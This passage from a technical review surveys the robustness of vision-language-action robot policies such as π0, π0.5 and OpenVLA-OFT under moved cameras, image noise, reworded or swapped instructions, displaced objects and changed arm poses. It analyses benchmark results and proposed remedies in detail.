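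The wrist camera stays close to the object and moves with the hand. Fei and colleagues argue that lighting changes have little effect on its view, and that this explains much of the models' robustness to them. The table supports this explanation, since removing the wrist camera lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 85.8% to 68.2% under changed lighting. When the external camera is moved, removing the wrist camera lowers the success rate from 59.7% to 16.8%.

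But LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a robot with a wrist camera always keeps one view from the usual position. In a kitchen, though, grease can cover the wrist lens, the gripper can hide the pill box from it, and the wrist camera may not see the box at all until the hand gets close. A second view also doesn't always help. π0 takes several images and still fell to 15.8%, while π0-FAST, which has the same basic design but encodes its movements differently, kept 66.4%.

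### Newer models on the same test

π0.5 has largely overcome changes of light and background in this simulator. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, list its success rates as 96.9% on unchanged tasks, 96.1% with changed light, 95.2% with a new background, 86.7% with image noise and 72.0% with a moved camera. They take these figures from *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026). So the camera problem is much smaller than it was for π0, but it remains the largest of the four visual ones.

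Tsagkas and colleagues' own model, w²VLA, is a particularly clear example of a policy that tolerates image noise but usually fails when the camera is moved. It splits an instruction into a skill, such as "pick up", and an object, such as "banana". One part of the network marks the object's position on the image as a heatmap (a grid that is bright where the object is), and the rest turns the heatmap and the skill into movement. This design makes the policy less dependent on colour and texture. Its success rate was 88.6% on unchanged tasks, 88.1% with image noise and 9.8% with a moved camera.

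In this experiment, the heatmap marking the object's pixels came from the simulator, because some LIBERO objects do not look like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box). The model therefore had the object's correct position in the image and still sent the hand to the wrong place. Better object recognition would not have helped, because the error lay in converting image position to movement, which the policy had learned for one camera. The 88.1% under noise also deserves some caution, because blur could not degrade the simulator's heatmap.

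A model can score well overall and still be weak when the camera has been moved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all seven perturbations of LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5 in its own comparison, and 98.2% on unchanged tasks. With a moved camera, its model scores 60.9%, 14.9 points behind the best rival.

Far more training data might also help a policy cope with unfamiliar views. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a world-action model trained in three stages, each on at least 30,000 hours of recordings. Together, the recordings cover robots, simulators and people. The team trained four versions with different amounts of data in the last stage, then tested them on real robots with scenes, lighting and objects kept out of training, without practice on the individual tasks.

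On the robot that supplied the most training data, the average success rate over 100 short tasks rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 44.1% with 30,000 hours. The test did not isolate the effect of the camera, and tasks such as pulling a zip are hard in any light, so the gain may not extend to a moved camera.

### Training on varied views

The simplest remedy is to include the expected changes in the training data. Fei and colleagues took the recorded movements from the original LIBERO demonstrations and replayed them in altered scenes. The movements still worked in most scenes, because moving a camera or changing the light does not move the objects. A program discarded the failed replays, leaving more than 20,000 successful ones. The researchers then continued training OpenVLA-OFT on these.

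Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. It also rose from 78.6% to 89.3% with image noise, from 91.0% to 93.9% with changed backgrounds, and from 92.7% to 94.9% with changed lighting. The starting figures come from a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together, so they differ slightly from those in the table.

The training and test views were very similar. According to the supplement, their camera angles differed by 5°. The 92.8% result therefore shows that a policy can learn to handle a range of views if the training data cover that range densely, but it gives little indication of what would happen outside the range. The cookie test does not settle this either, because it did not compare a robot before and after this training.

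Guo et al. (2026), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, addressed 17 perturbations of several kinds together. Their method, RobustVLA, raised the average success rate on LIBERO by 12.6 points for π0 and 10.4 points for OpenVLA. On a real FR5 arm under four kinds of perturbation, it beat π0 by 65.6% in success rate with only 25 demonstrations and by 30% with plentiful demonstrations. The advantage shrank as π0 saw more demonstrations, so more data can provide some of the benefit of a special method.

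### Requiring the same movement from two views

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 with an added requirement that it respond in the same way to two pictures of the same moment, which varied data alone do not force a policy to do. They reset the simulator to saved moments from demonstrations and rendered each one twice, once from the usual camera and once from a moved one. The two images in each of the resulting 338,575 pairs share the same objects, instruction, arm posture and correct movement.

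π0.5 produces a chunk of movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity *v*, the direction and size of the adjustment. The new training objective is

L = L_demo + λ · ‖v(o′) − v(o)‖²

L_demo measures how far the velocities for both images are from those that lead to the operator's movement. The second term compares the velocity for *o*, the image from the usual camera, with the velocity for *o′*, the image from the moved camera, and λ is 0.1. L_demo already pushes both views toward the same movement, but the second term multiplies the penalty on disagreement between them by about 2.8.

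The team masked the wrist camera throughout so that the robot could not rely on an undisturbed view. π0.5 trained from one fixed camera scored 91.1% from that camera and 16.8% with the camera moved. The other paper reports 72.0% for π0.5 on the same perturbation, but the two versions had different training, so the wrist camera may not explain the whole difference. Even turning the camera on the spot by 2° to 10° lowered the score to 45.7%, and moving it further away lowered it to 1.1%.

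| Training of π0.5, wrist camera masked | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed camera | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus's public camera data | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Paired views, no consistency term | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views with consistency term | 94.2% | 87.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on varied views, and the consistency term adds another 7.4 points. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that the term compared images from different moments, success with a moved camera fell to 25.8%. The benefit therefore depends on matching images from the same physical moment, and engineers cannot get it by pairing recordings from separate demonstrations.

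The moved cameras in training came from the same range of positions as those in the test, so Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of that range left out of training. The consistency term still helped at new angles around the table, at new distances and when the camera was rotated further in place. But when the camera was raised from 8° of elevation in training to 15° in the test, the policy did worse than one trained without the term. The restricted training also reduced success from the usual camera position.

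Evidence from a real robot also supports this remedy. Three synchronised cameras recorded demonstrations of putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop lid and taking headphones off a stand. The researchers then placed a single camera at three positions absent from the training data. Success rose from 48 of 90 trials (53.3%) without the consistency term to 67 of 90 (74.4%) with it. From familiar positions, the two policies had almost the same number of successes, at 80 and 79 of 90. The headphones remained difficult, with 14 successes in 30 trials from the new positions, because the thin band was often hidden from the camera as the robot grasped it.

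The need for synchronised cameras rules out most existing robot recordings, which have a single external view. Huang and colleagues also note that they did not test moving cameras or mobile robots. A humanoid's head cameras move whenever it leans or turns, so the results for a fixed camera beside a table do not apply directly to a robot walking through a kitchen.

### Measuring movement from the camera

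Li and colleagues' model, CamVLA, has one output for the movement as seen from the camera (Δp_camera) and another that estimates the camera's position and angle relative to the robot's base. An ordinary calculation then multiplies the movement by the estimated rotation R to get the arm command. If the box is to the left of the hand in the picture, the first output is "left" wherever the camera stands, and only the second output has to change when the camera moves.

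Some earlier methods give the policy the camera's measured position and orientation. This works while the measurement is accurate, but a knock to the camera makes it wrong, and nothing alerts the robot to the error. CamVLA instead estimates both from the image, without a depth sensor or a new measurement. A poor estimate of the camera's rotation, R, still misdirects the arm, but an error in the estimated distance to the camera does not, because the model outputs a displacement rather than a destination.

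In simulation, the researchers trained on views spaced 15° apart around the robot and tested on views in between, each 5° from the nearest training view. Across six tasks, π0 averaged 33.2% without CamVLA and 51.4% with it. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 averaged 28.4% without CamVLA and 38.4% with it. Both models scored low without CamVLA even though every test camera was very close to a training position.

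The real-robot experiment used a Franka arm, five household tasks and demonstrations from five camera positions. The test cameras started at three of these positions and then moved around the robot by up to 15°.

| Model | Usual position | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
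| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

CamVLA did better than the baselines at every angle, but it still failed in about two thirds of trials at 15°. Li and colleagues stopped there because both kinds of model did poorly beyond it. They call the 15° result robust, but it is robust only compared with the baselines. An owner would be unlikely to accept a robot whose success rate drops to one in three when someone bumps its camera.

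*Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* instead builds the policy around a network already trained to represent the geometry of scenes. With moved cameras, it reports a gain of 9.7 points over competing models on LIBERO-Plus and better results than its baselines on a real robot. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest a related fix for w²VLA, converting each heatmap into three-dimensional positions measured from the robot's base. That would require depth measurements and a calibrated camera, so the system would again need to know where the camera is.

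### Average and worst-case perturbations

A robot can have an excellent average and still be useless under one particular condition. Let s(c) be its success rate under condition c, and p(c) the share of its working time in which that condition occurs. Then

average success = Σ p(c) · s(c)

worst-case success = the smallest s(c) among the allowed conditions

Suppose π0's simulated success rates held in a real kitchen, and someone knocked the camera out of place on one day in a hundred. The average success rate would be 0.99 × 94.2% + 0.01 × 15.8%, or about 93.4%, less than one percentage point below the 94.2% for an undisturbed robot. But on the day the camera was knocked, about five in six errands would fail. For a person who needs tablets that day, the worst-case rate matters more than the average.

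A robot's worst-case performance depends on which conditions the test allows. If the camera lens can be fully covered, every vision-guided robot will fail. Engineers therefore have to set limits, such as a camera turned by no more than 5° or a room no darker than a given level, and search within them for the most harmful condition. Testing twenty conditions identifies the worst of those twenty, but an untested condition between them may be worse. An attacker who computes a misleading pattern can usually do more damage than accidental blur.

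Training can likewise target the average or the worst case. Ordinary training on varied images lowers the average error, so a rare view has little influence on the result. Worst-case training repeatedly searches a chosen set of changes for the one that currently produces the largest error, and trains on it. This protects better against changes in that set, but it can reduce accuracy somewhat in ordinary conditions and does not guarantee robustness to changes outside the set.

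### Vision-language models used as planners

The planner also uses images, for instance to check whether the hand is holding the pill box before the robot walks away. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models of the general kind that planners use. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about images altered in 49 ways, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings.

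How bad an image looked to a person poorly predicted how much it harmed the answers. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which shifts pixels slightly as textured glass does, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling (changing an image's resolution) and geometric distortion. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 strongest corruptions.

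So these models, like the VLAs, cope better with changes in brightness than with changes in geometry. The causes may differ, because answering a question doesn't require converting anything into movement. For engineers, the resampling result is the most practical, because the software between the camera and the planner often resizes images. An update to that software could reduce the planner's accuracy even if the camera and the room stay the same.

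The benchmark also shows that an average can hide large losses. Qwen3-VL-4B lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in only about five of the 133 settings, but it lost 26.3 points in the worst one. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 29.4 points in its worst setting.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) gives a more favourable account, reporting that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common image faults, presumably because their training images contain plenty of them. This partly agrees with VLM-RobustBench, where most mild corruptions also did little harm. But *Response Wide Shut?* also found that visual information passes poorly from the image-processing part of a model into its answers, so a model may look robust to image damage because it hardly uses the image.

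Saxena and colleagues correct for this by comparing each loss with the benefit the model gets from having an image at all:

relative loss = (accuracy with clean image − accuracy with altered image) / (accuracy with clean image − accuracy with no image)

Gemma-3-12B's worst loss was 32.1 points on MMBench and 9.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions that models can partly answer from the text. Those losses were 73% and 92% of the benefit the model got from the image, so it was getting almost nothing from the picture on MMMU-Pro, even though its score fell less there.

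Neither paper tested planners on robots, and VLM-RobustBench did not include Google's Gemini models. The relative loss would still be a useful measure for a planner that checks grasps. If most grasps succeed, the planner can answer "yes, the hand is holding the box" without using the image and usually be right. Blurring the camera image would then leave its score almost unchanged.

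## Instructions the robot misreads or ignores

Rewording the instructions did surprisingly little harm to most models in LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences such as "push the plate to the front of the stove". Some rewrites added an irrelevant opening, such as "before turning on the burner". Others replaced nouns with descriptions, calling the plate "the flat surface used for holding food", or asked for the result indirectly. Across ten models, success rates fell by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the smallest loss for any perturbation except new backgrounds. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

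Fei and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether a VLA keeps the command of English that its language model had before robot training. The results point to an explanation less favorable to the VLA.

### Blank instructions and swapped objects

LIBERO's 40 tasks come in four groups of ten. In the Object group, the robot puts a named grocery item into a basket. In the Spatial group, it picks up a black bowl from various places. The Goal group has different tasks in a single scene, and the Long group has tasks with several steps.

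Fei and colleagues first removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks without it, so the images alone were enough to determine which item the robot fetched.

They then changed the instruction to name a different item in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, with a particularly steep fall for OpenVLA-OFT. In the runs the paper shows, the robot carried on with the task it had learned for that scene. It put the alphabet soup in the basket when asked for the butter, and fetched the butter when asked for the tomato sauce.

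A stable score under rewording can mean that the policy is ignoring the instruction. Such a policy moves the same way after a paraphrase as after the original, but so does a policy that understands both. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the instruction's meaning and check whether the robot's movement changes too.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar blank-instruction test on three models. Each cell gives the success rate with the usual instruction, then without one.

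| Task group | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% → 83.2% | 96.8% → 28.0% | 98.8% → 68.2% |
| Object | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.8% → 26.8% | 98.2% → 56.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% → 10.0% | 95.8% → 3.4% | 98.0% → 10.2% |
| Long | 94.5% → 85.0% | 85.2% → 15.6% | 92.4% → 71.6% |

The two papers differ on which tasks OpenVLA-OFT needs its instruction for. Fei and colleagues report a large drop in score only in the Long group, and suggest that longer tasks require more guidance. Fang and colleagues report that the Long score falls by less than ten points, while the Goal score collapses.

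The sharp drop in the Goal group is easier to explain. All ten Goal tasks share a scene, so the robot cannot tell from the images which task the person wants. A robot that always performed the same task would succeed in one trial in ten, which is almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored. Rewording the instructions also hurt OpenVLA-OFT most in the Goal group, where it scored 53.2%, compared with 99.0% in the Object group.

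π0's low scores with a blank instruction do not prove that it had been using the words well, because a blank instruction is itself an unfamiliar input and may have lowered the scores on its own. An unchanged score is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model did not need the words to reach that score.

### How the words become redundant

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to the way engineers collect demonstrations. An operator usually repeats one task many times in a fixed scene. In the resulting data, a cabinet in the picture almost always goes with "open the cabinet", and the sentence adds nothing that the picture has not already supplied. In symbols,

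I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here *v* is the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the movement. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction when the scene is known, and H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty when the movement is known too. The left side, the conditional mutual information, measures how strongly the movement depends on the instruction beyond what the scene explains.

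If each scene appears with only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so the left side must be zero too. The demonstrations then contain no evidence that words affect movement, and training a network only to imitate them does not teach it that link. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, H(ℓ | v) would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which leaves plenty to learn from the words.

Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model without any instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. On LIBERO, it scored 90.2% on the Spatial tasks, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but only 9.8% on Goal. Because the model was trained without instructions, their absence during testing was not unfamiliar and cannot explain these results.

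The evidence from more varied recordings is less clear. When Lian and colleagues trained on two large sets of real robot demonstrations, the error in predicting the operator's movements was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these errors comparable, but the error is about 60% higher without instructions, which suggests the instructions carried some useful information. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the training scenes, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary model of the same design succeeded in 55.2% of attempts.

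### Other tasks, simulators and robots

Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new, feasible tasks for LIBERO's scenes. They counted how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the scene's original task. The table shows their results beside the scores for reworded instructions. The rewording score for π0.5 comes from Tsagkas and colleagues.

| Model | Usual instruction | Reworded | New task: did the new one | New task: did the old one |
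|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 lost the most performance when instructions were reworded, but it also did the old task least often when given a new instruction. A tester who looked only at the rewording results would rank OpenVLA-OFT well above π0, even though OpenVLA-OFT almost never did what the new instruction asked.

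A robot can also fail a new task because it lacks the skill. To separate the two causes, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from 15 of the scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the familiar object had been drawing the hand away. Distraction explains only part of the problem, however, because most trials still failed without the object.

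In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a different simulator, with 28 tasks for one or two robot arms, to test four changes to the instruction: a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random English words, and no instruction. They tested two models, π0.5 and a much smaller network, ACT, which they gave a language input and trained from scratch.

None of the four changes made much difference to ACT. Paraphrasing the instruction changed its success by less than 1%, and it carried on with the original task even when the instruction described another. Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores the language input. They also tested ACT on a real arm without instructions, but did not test π0.5 on it.

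π0.5 behaved very differently. With two arms, it lost 63.6% of its usual success after a paraphrase, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with another task's instruction and 91.2% with random words. The loss with another task's instruction is partly to its credit, because the test still scored the original task and an obedient robot would have scored zero. The loss after a paraphrase is the worrying one, since the right movement had not changed.

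These percentages rest on few successes, because π0.5 with two arms completed only 12.6% of its tasks under normal conditions. The paper also reports a loss of 24.0 for the same paraphrase test, apparently in percentage points and only for tasks the robot could already do at least 10% of the time. That is still far worse than the 10.4-point loss in LIBERO-Plus, so an engineer cannot assume that π0.5 will handle reworded instructions after training on new tasks.

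Random words did much more harm than silence. That matters for any robot whose speech recogniser sometimes writes text when nobody has spoken.

Tsagkas and colleagues found the same kind of fault on a real arm, the low-cost SO-101. In one scenario, they recorded 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot by 90° and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 centimetres. They then swapped the actions, for example by asking the robot to rotate the banana. π0.5 usually went to the banana but moved it back 5 centimetres instead of rotating it.

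Each trial in this experiment could earn one point for the right object, one for the right action and one for completing the task. Across four such scenarios, π0.5 scored 95.8% on familiar pairs and 38.2% on swapped ones. OTTER, a VLA that keeps its vision-language model unchanged during robot training, fell from 93.8% to 30.6%. A robot that always chose the right object but performed the wrong action on it would score 33.3%.

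The robot's movement depended on the noun but not the verb, which fits Lian and colleagues' explanation. Both objects were on the table, so the robot needed the noun to choose between them. Once the object was identified, the verb was redundant because the demonstrations showed only one action for each object. Similarly, a household robot whose demonstrations with a kettle showed only pouring might pour from it when asked to move it away from the edge.

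The instruction can also have too much influence. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes vision-language-action models in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement even when the camera shows that the movement no longer fits the scene.

### Are the models or the benchmarks at fault?

The networks can use instructions when a task requires them. π0.5 completes 98.0% of the Goal tasks with instructions and about 10% without them. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups together scored 98.5% on reworded Object tasks and 47.6% on reworded Goal tasks, so the same weights can be almost unaffected by wording in one scene and highly sensitive to it in another.

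The LIBERO benchmark hides a robot's failure to follow instructions because the robot can succeed in three of its four task groups without them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) also object in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. A better benchmark would expose the failure but not fix it, because the training demonstrations cause it. A robot trained on one task per scene will still do that task when its owner asks for another.

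A real kitchen is most like the Goal group, because people make hundreds of requests involving the same counter and cupboards. In that group, the ten models in LIBERO-Plus scored between 21.5% and 56.6% on reworded instructions. Even then, the robots were working in a scene they had practised in, on tasks they had already learned.

Training on more varied sentences helps only a little. Fei and colleagues' additional training data, which made OpenVLA-OFT much better at handling moved cameras, also included thousands of demonstrations with reworded instructions, but success on reworded Goal tasks rose only from 47.6% to 55.1%. Demonstrating several tasks in each scene would address the cause more directly, though each new task requires more work from an operator.

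Fang and colleagues offer a cheaper correction that works while the robot runs. The computer calculates one movement with the instruction and another without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_blank + ω · (a_instruction − a_blank)

With ω = 1, the robot moves as it would have anyway, and larger values give the words more influence. In the more effective version, a separate network trained without language supplies a_blank. This version raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut the share of trials in which the model did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. On a real robot, success rose by an average of 17.2%.

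The correction raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on new tasks to only 2.1%, but it cut the share of trials in which the robot did the old task from 78.6% to 41.0%. That drop matters because a robot that fetches nothing is usually less dangerous than one that fetches the wrong medicine.

Lian and colleagues instead change the training, adding a reward for internal signals that can be used to recover the instruction. Their model reached a 66.5% success rate in SimplerEnv, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary version. With either method, success remains well below what the same models achieve on familiar instructions in LIBERO.

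### Five kinds of language failure

Paraphrase is only one way in which a sentence can cause trouble, and the right response differs from one kind to another:

- Paraphrase: the owner says "fetch my tablets" instead of "bring me the white pill box". The robot should make the same movement.
- Ambiguous reference: the owner says "bring me the pill box" when two are on the counter. The robot should find out which one.
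- Negation: the owner says "clear the table, but don't touch the candle". The robot should leave one object alone.
- False premise: the owner asks for the pill box by the kettle, but it is in the bathroom. The robot should report that the box is missing.
- Impossible request: the owner asks for the frying pan to go in a drawer that is too small for it. The robot should refuse and explain.

The benchmarks above mostly test paraphrases and changes of task. None of them measures how often robots fail on ambiguous references, negation or impossible requests.

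Their scoring would also have to change. When the pill box is missing, the best outcome is a robot that stays still and reports the problem. With an ordinary success rate, this is a failure, the same as dropping the box. A VLA that outputs only movements could not report the problem, and a robot needs some measure of its own uncertainty to ask a useful question.

Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, then told the robot to put the salad dressing in the basket. The gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup in that spot, the robot picked up the soup. It also made almost the same movement as before when the instruction was "xxx". The paper shows these as single examples and does not report how often they happen, but picking up the wrong object would be serious in a home where someone else's tablets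 stand in the usual place.

*LIBERO-PRO* is inconsistent about paraphrases. Its introduction describes models as severely sensitive to small changes in wording, but its results section says they appear stable under rewording and attributes this to memorisation. Both could be true of different models or task groups, as the LIBERO-Plus results suggest.

Negation is hard to learn from demonstrations because each recording pairs a sentence with something the operator did, and recordings rarely show an operator leaving a candle alone. A policy that associates the word "candle" with reaching for candles could reach for one even when told not to.

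### Putting a planner in front

Engineers can have a planner translate free speech into a small set of standard commands, without changing how the VLA processes English. The planner would turn both "Fetch my tablets" and "bring me the white pill box" into the same command and send that to the VLA.

Tsagkas and colleagues' w²VLA uses this arrangement, since it takes a skill and an object as input rather than a sentence. In their example, a person asks for the table to be cleaned up, with the produce on a blue plate and the contents of the mug in a bowl. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the request, a photograph and a list of seven skills, and returned eight commands. The commands were to put a banana, a carrot and a red pepper on the plate, then pick up the mug by its handle and pour its contents into the bowl.

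A planner can also help with new combinations of familiar tasks. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. A planner would give the model each task as a separate command.

On LIBERO-Plus, w²VLA scored 88.6% with both the original and the reworded instructions. Rewording lowered π0.5's score by 10.4 points and OTTER's from 77.2% to 20.6%. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute w²VLA's result to its interface rather than to any skill with language, because the planner sends the policy the same command however the instruction is worded.

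The result depends on a planner that makes no mistakes. The paper lists the commands for LIBERO's 40 original instructions but gives no error rate for the planner on the reworded instructions. If the planner misread one instruction in twenty and each misreading ruined the task, w²VLA's score would fall to about 84.2%, below π0.5's 86.5%. As in the camera test, the simulator also supplied each object's location, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could find what the planner named.

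Standard commands do not help when a VLA ignores them. Given the short, clear command "Rotate the banana", π0.5 still moved the banana back. w²VLA did much better on the swapped pairs, scoring 91.7%, but it processes object and skill separately and was trained with one set of image features hidden at random during half of its training. Without the hiding, its score on swapped pairs in one scenario fell from 94.4% to 58.3%.

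Small words are still difficult, even in standard commands. Several commands in the Spatial group differ only by a preposition, such as "on the ramekin" and "next to the ramekin". The researchers had to subtract what the encoded commands had in common before w²VLA could use them. A home robot that confused these prepositions could put a cup of tea on a laptop instead of next to it.

A planner helps with negation. It can handle "don't touch the candle" by leaving the candle out of its list of commands, so the VLA never needs to process the word "don't". But if the planner misses the word, or the speech recogniser has already dropped it, the list will include a command to pick up the candle. That command is well formed, uses a skill the robot has and names an object on the table.

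This plan is fluent but wrong, and an automatic check of its form will not catch it. Because w²VLA has a fixed list of skills, a program can reject an invented one before the robot moves. Tsagkas and colleagues add that a robot given a wrong object name will fail to locate the object rather than silently do the wrong thing. That is true only when nothing in the room matches the name, and here the robot will find the candle because it is in the room.

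The robot may act even when the named object is missing. To locate an object, w²VLA scores each part of the image by how well it matches the name, then scales the scores to add up to one. Some part of the image therefore always scores highest, even if the object is absent. In LIBERO's Object group, where the simulated groceries look little like what their names describe, the highest score was not on the right object in any of 3,775 steps. An engineer would need to add a separate check that the match is strong enough before the arm moves.

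## Unfamiliar positions and errors that grow during movement

Even with the right instruction, clean camera lenses and only one white box on the counter, the robot still has to reach the box wherever someone has left it, starting from whatever posture its arm is in. Some policies fail because they have learned to reach toward a few places rather than to find the object. Others start correctly and then drift, and each small error makes the next one more likely.

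### Memorised positions

*Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenVLA could pick up an object from different positions. The robot succeeded only when the object was at one of two positions from its training. Even at those positions, its success rate never exceeded 50%.

That ceiling is consistent with Pang and colleagues' finding that the robot reached at random toward one of the two trained positions, without using the camera to locate the object. The hand therefore goes to the right place half the time when the object is at one of those positions, and always misses when it is anywhere else.

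This failure is odder than the ignored instructions in LIBERO, where the words added nothing to what the scene already showed. In this case, the image showed which way the operator had reached, so a policy that used it would have matched the recordings better. A tester who placed the object only at the trained positions would see the robot succeed about half the time and might blame a weak grip. Trying a third position would show that the policy was not using the image to decide where to reach.

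OpenVLA is one of the weaker models in LIBERO-Plus, so newer models may not show the result as strongly. But Fei and colleagues found a milder version of it in several others. Their layout perturbation either adds unfamiliar objects from a set of 416 to the table or moves and turns the target object. The target keeps its spatial relation to its neighbours, so a bowl next to the cookie box stays next to it. The table shows six models' results for this perturbation and for a changed starting pose.

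| Model | Unchanged | Changed layout | Changed starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 72.3% | 43.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 50.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 6.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 70.3% | 24.8% |

The layout scores combine the effects of adding objects and moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, extra objects lowered success only slightly for five models, including π0 and UniVLA, while moving the target lowered it greatly. They conclude that the models had learned where the target usually stands rather than what it is.

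The models did well when extra objects were added to the table but badly when the target was moved. They may focus on the target, as the first result has been taken to show, but a policy that reaches to a memorised spot would also pass that test, because clutter elsewhere on the table doesn't move the target. Only the test with a moved target can distinguish between these explanations.

Clutter also caused failures. In some of the failures the paper shows, the robot mistook a neighbouring object for the plate. In another, the arm hit an added object because it did not turn far enough to get round it.

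### A different starting pose

Changing the arm's starting pose leaves every object in its usual place. Fei and colleagues altered the joint angles by a Euclidean norm of 0.1 to 0.5, apparently in radians. At the largest change, a single joint moving alone would turn by about 29°, while all seven joints moving equally would each turn by about 11°.

From the new starting pose, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 37.2%, and π0 from 94.2% to 6.6%. The average loss across all ten models was about 60 percentage points, even though the pose was only slightly different and made the task no harder.

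A likely reason is that a movement that takes the hand to the box from the usual pose ends somewhere else when the arm starts from a new one. To succeed, the policy has to compare the hand's position with the box's and correct the difference. If operators nearly always start from the same pose, their recordings contain few examples of that correction. The failures in the paper fit this explanation, since the arm took a wrong path and stopped in the wrong place.

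π0 also receives the arm's joint angles as an input, so a new pose gives it unfamiliar numbers as well as an unfamiliar image. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA uses only the image and the instruction and did no better.

The wrist camera helped greatly when the external camera moved, but it did not help when the arm was in a new pose. OpenVLA-OFT scored 37.2% with the wrist camera and 43.7% without it. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so a new pose changes its image too.

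Fei and colleagues' additional training raised success with a moved camera to 92.8%, but it raised success from a new starting pose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. UniVLA scored 46.2% on the same tasks without extra training. The additional data contained no changed starting poses, so the experiment shows only that training with new images and wording helps little with new poses. Training with varied poses might work much better.

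The data has this gap because the researchers replayed recorded movements in altered scenes. If the arm starts elsewhere or the box has moved, the recorded movement leads to the wrong place. Fei and colleagues similarly left out displaced objects because automatically generated movements were too unreliable. Covering these cases would require operators to record new demonstrations or a program to compute a correct path.

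### Several changes at once

Conditions in a real kitchen rarely change one at a time. If a humanoid stops 10 centimetres to the left of its usual place at the counter, its cameras face the kettle from a different angle, and the pill box's position relative to its arm changes too.

Suppose two changes, A and B, act independently, so that each removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. Then

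predicted success with both = s(A) · s(B) / s(neither)

where s is the success rate under the condition in brackets. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on unchanged tasks, 59.7% with a moved camera and 76.7% with image noise. Independence therefore predicts about 47% with both.

Fei and colleagues measured such pairs with OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 trials for each condition. The rates for single changes in this experiment differ slightly from those in their main experiment. The predictions in the table use the formula above, with 97.1% as the rate for unchanged tasks.

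| Pair of changes | First alone | Second alone | Predicted with both | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera, image noise | 57.3% | 71.5% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| New background, moved camera | 85.8% | 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| New background, image noise | 85.8% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| New starting pose, image noise | 39.1% | 71.5% | 28.8% | 22.2% |
| Moved camera, new starting pose | 57.3% | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
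| Changed layout, changed light | 71.8% | 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

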